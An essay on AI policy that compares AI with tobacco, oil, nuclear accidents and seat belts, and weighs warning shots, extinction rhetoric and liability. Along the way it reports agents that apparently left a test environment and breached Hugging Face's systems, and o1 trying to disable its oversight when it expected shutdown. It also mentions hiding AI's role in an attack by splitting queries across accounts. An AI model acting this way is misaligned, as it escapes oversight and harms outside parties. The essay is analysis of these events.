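Bommasani and colleagues, academics who advised California on AI, drew explicitly on history. From tobacco, they concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about a danger, and that somebody independent should check it. Cigarette companies had publicly emphasised doubt about the harm of smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. They also successfully opposed stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones on every pack.

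Bommasani and colleagues' second example is the oil industry. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have led to better policy. They also conclude that governments should accept simulations as evidence rather than wait for observed harm.

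The tobacco lesson is well supported, because well over half of smokers in 1966 thought most people would not be convinced that smoking was harmful until the industry admitted it. The oil example is weaker evidence for disclosure. By 1997 American senators had ample warning about climate change from independent scientists but still opposed a treaty like Kyoto because of its cost and its exemption of developing countries. Better information about Exxon's research would not have removed either objection. AI companies' disclosures might inform a similar dispute about China but not settle it.

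Bommasani and colleagues also present seat belts as proof that a safety rule need not spoil a product. Belts do not stop a car from carrying people, and the 1968 rule did not make American manufacturers less competitive. But most drivers did not wear their belts until states required it, so the example is as much about enforcement as about design.

They acknowledge limits to their comparisons. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. They note that seat belts and tobacco rules mostly protect the person who follows them and work within one country's borders, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. They also say society has only a fraction of the time to deal with AI that it took over seat belts.

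### Whether an accident would bring action

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible to them or to the public. Some past events support this view. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records that Italy closed all its nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to an American law requiring tankers to have double hulls. The harm need not be large. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, did too little harm to measure, yet no company began building another reactor in the country for decades. However, many planned reactors had already been cancelled before the accident, and a list of famous events cannot show how often such events are ignored.

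The Hugging Face breach also got attention quickly. Besides the kill-switch bill, it led senators from both parties to demand information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). But LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that three leading senators were working on a safety bill mainly because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon's public warning may have influenced senators as much as the breach did.

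The essay *Warning shots* argues that no disaster is needed to make politicians act on AI, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too, whereas in earlier cases their own lives were seldom at stake. It compares this with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the essay acknowledges that the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament after the Second World War and could not agree on how to do it. Leaders may therefore understand a danger to themselves and still fear their rivals more.

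*If Anyone Builds It* gives the pessimistic case. Experts had warned for years that a virus made more dangerous for research might escape from a laboratory. COVID-19, which may or may not have started that way, killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban the riskiest experiments. A reply to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, an essay that draws a similar lesson, argues that one case is not enough evidence and that other factors matter, such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally and whether a response is ready.

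An accident can also lead people to act against the wrong thing. AI Impacts notes that opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries after mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours halting the development of more capable AI, tries to predict which events would work as warning shots. An event would have to be sudden and shocking, come early enough, and turn people against further development. People would also have to believe that AI had caused it, and a workable policy would have to be ready. A pandemic would probably not convince people that AI was the cause, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a careful attacker could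 hide AI's role by spreading questions over several accounts and models. A cyberattack is easier to trace to AI because agents work faster than people can.

A cyberattack's effect on daily life seems to matter more than the technical damage it does. In 2015 an attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and drew little attention outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without damaging the pipeline itself. The company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

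Even a shocking event may not produce a treaty. Countries agreed on two nuclear safety treaties within five months of Chernobyl, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and the Soviet Union belonged to it. Fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, experts could draft the rules quickly, and Soviet leaders had political reasons to cooperate. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which had the same top severity rating, countries agreed only on a non-binding plan.

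The July breach had only one of those advantages, a known cause, which emerged five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The breach did little visible harm abroad, and no international body has comparable authority over AI. Governments could start building one before a worse accident happens. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event works as a warning to the public only if people already know what it would prove and can see what to do next.

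### Whom extinction warnings serve

Some critics think warnings about extinction help the companies that issue them. Tobacco companies asked for more research into the harm their products were already doing, whereas AI executives draw attention to possible future harm, according to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Politicians had been discussing discrimination and deepfakes when Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023. None of the executives observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the American companies' voluntary rules.

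The sequence is suggestive but does not show what the executives intended, and Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely. A company can also benefit from a true warning, and many scientists with nothing to sell have given the same one. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people care less about immediate harms.

The reaction to the Hugging Face breach gives the critics a better example. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company called it a "warning shot" to the world. OpenAI had also argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive called for every defender to have broad access to AI. They may be right, but an AI company, unlike a CFC producer facing the ozone warning,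 can recommend more of its own product as the remedy, so fear of AI may increase sales.

Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that journalists accepted the industry's account too readily. Higgins says OpenAI simply failed to restrict its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. Khlaaf's criticism of the test environment supports part of this argument. But Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew OpenAI was responsible, so the incident was not a marketing story. Poor security and capable agents probably both contributed.

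### Ordinary law for a normal technology

Another view is that AI is a normal technology, more like the internet than a nuclear weapon, and that ordinary law can manage it. According to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim of the attack, although it also depends on developers being free to share models.

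Courts already deal with break-ins, fraud and defective products. A legal charity has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a rule for developers: "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability of this kind would supply the price missing from the table, and it suits harm to users and much misuse, where a victim can sue.

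It works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is

$$0.001 \times \$500 \text{ billion} = \$0.5 \text{ billion}$$

Liability alone would give an AI company reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger justifies, and no reason to spend anything if nobody were left to sue.

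The early internet shows that ordinary law can punish someone who causes harm but may leave the underlying weaknesses in place. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the network. It copied itself out of control and within a day had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines. Although the internet had no special rules, prosecutors used a two-year-old computer crime law to convict Morris. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the weaknesses the program had exploited remained, and became harder to remove as businesses built on them.

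### Harm that cannot be counted first

The evidence on sleep position, smoking and seat belts came from counting victims, and doctors could correct their advice when they found that side sleeping was risky too. Learning from victims in this way is painful but workable for harm to chatbot users and most misuse of AI. It would not work if people permanently lost control of AI, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

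The ozone case comes closest, because Americans acted on a theory before anyone had observed the damage. But chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and the ozone layer could recover once production fell. The Year 2000 fault was even easier to check, because anyone could set a computer's clock forward. Bommasani and colleagues describe laboratory tests for early signs of similar trouble in AI models that are now several generations old. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5 per cent of cases when it was led to believe that it would be shut down. Such tests show what a model does in an artificial situation, but developers have no equivalent way to check what its successors will do.

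Bommasani and colleagues quote an international group of scientists on the resulting dilemma, which is that early precautions may prove unnecessary and late ones may be useless. The British government faced a milder version with climate change. Its 2006 review used projections to estimate that inaction could cost 5 per cent of world income a year or more, compared with about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Applying the same reasoning to loss of control of AI requires a probability, which cannot be estimated from past cases. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability would justify almost any precaution, so sceptics are right to ask for evidence that the danger is real.

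Near misses are probably the best evidence available. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI developers cannot learn this way, because they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare without finding out what went wrong inside it. That is only partly true of the July breach. Investigators could trace the models' route and repair the flaws along it, though this would not explain why the models left the test.

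Outsiders can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. Booth reports that the new laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to reveal the breach. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and there is no public count of them.
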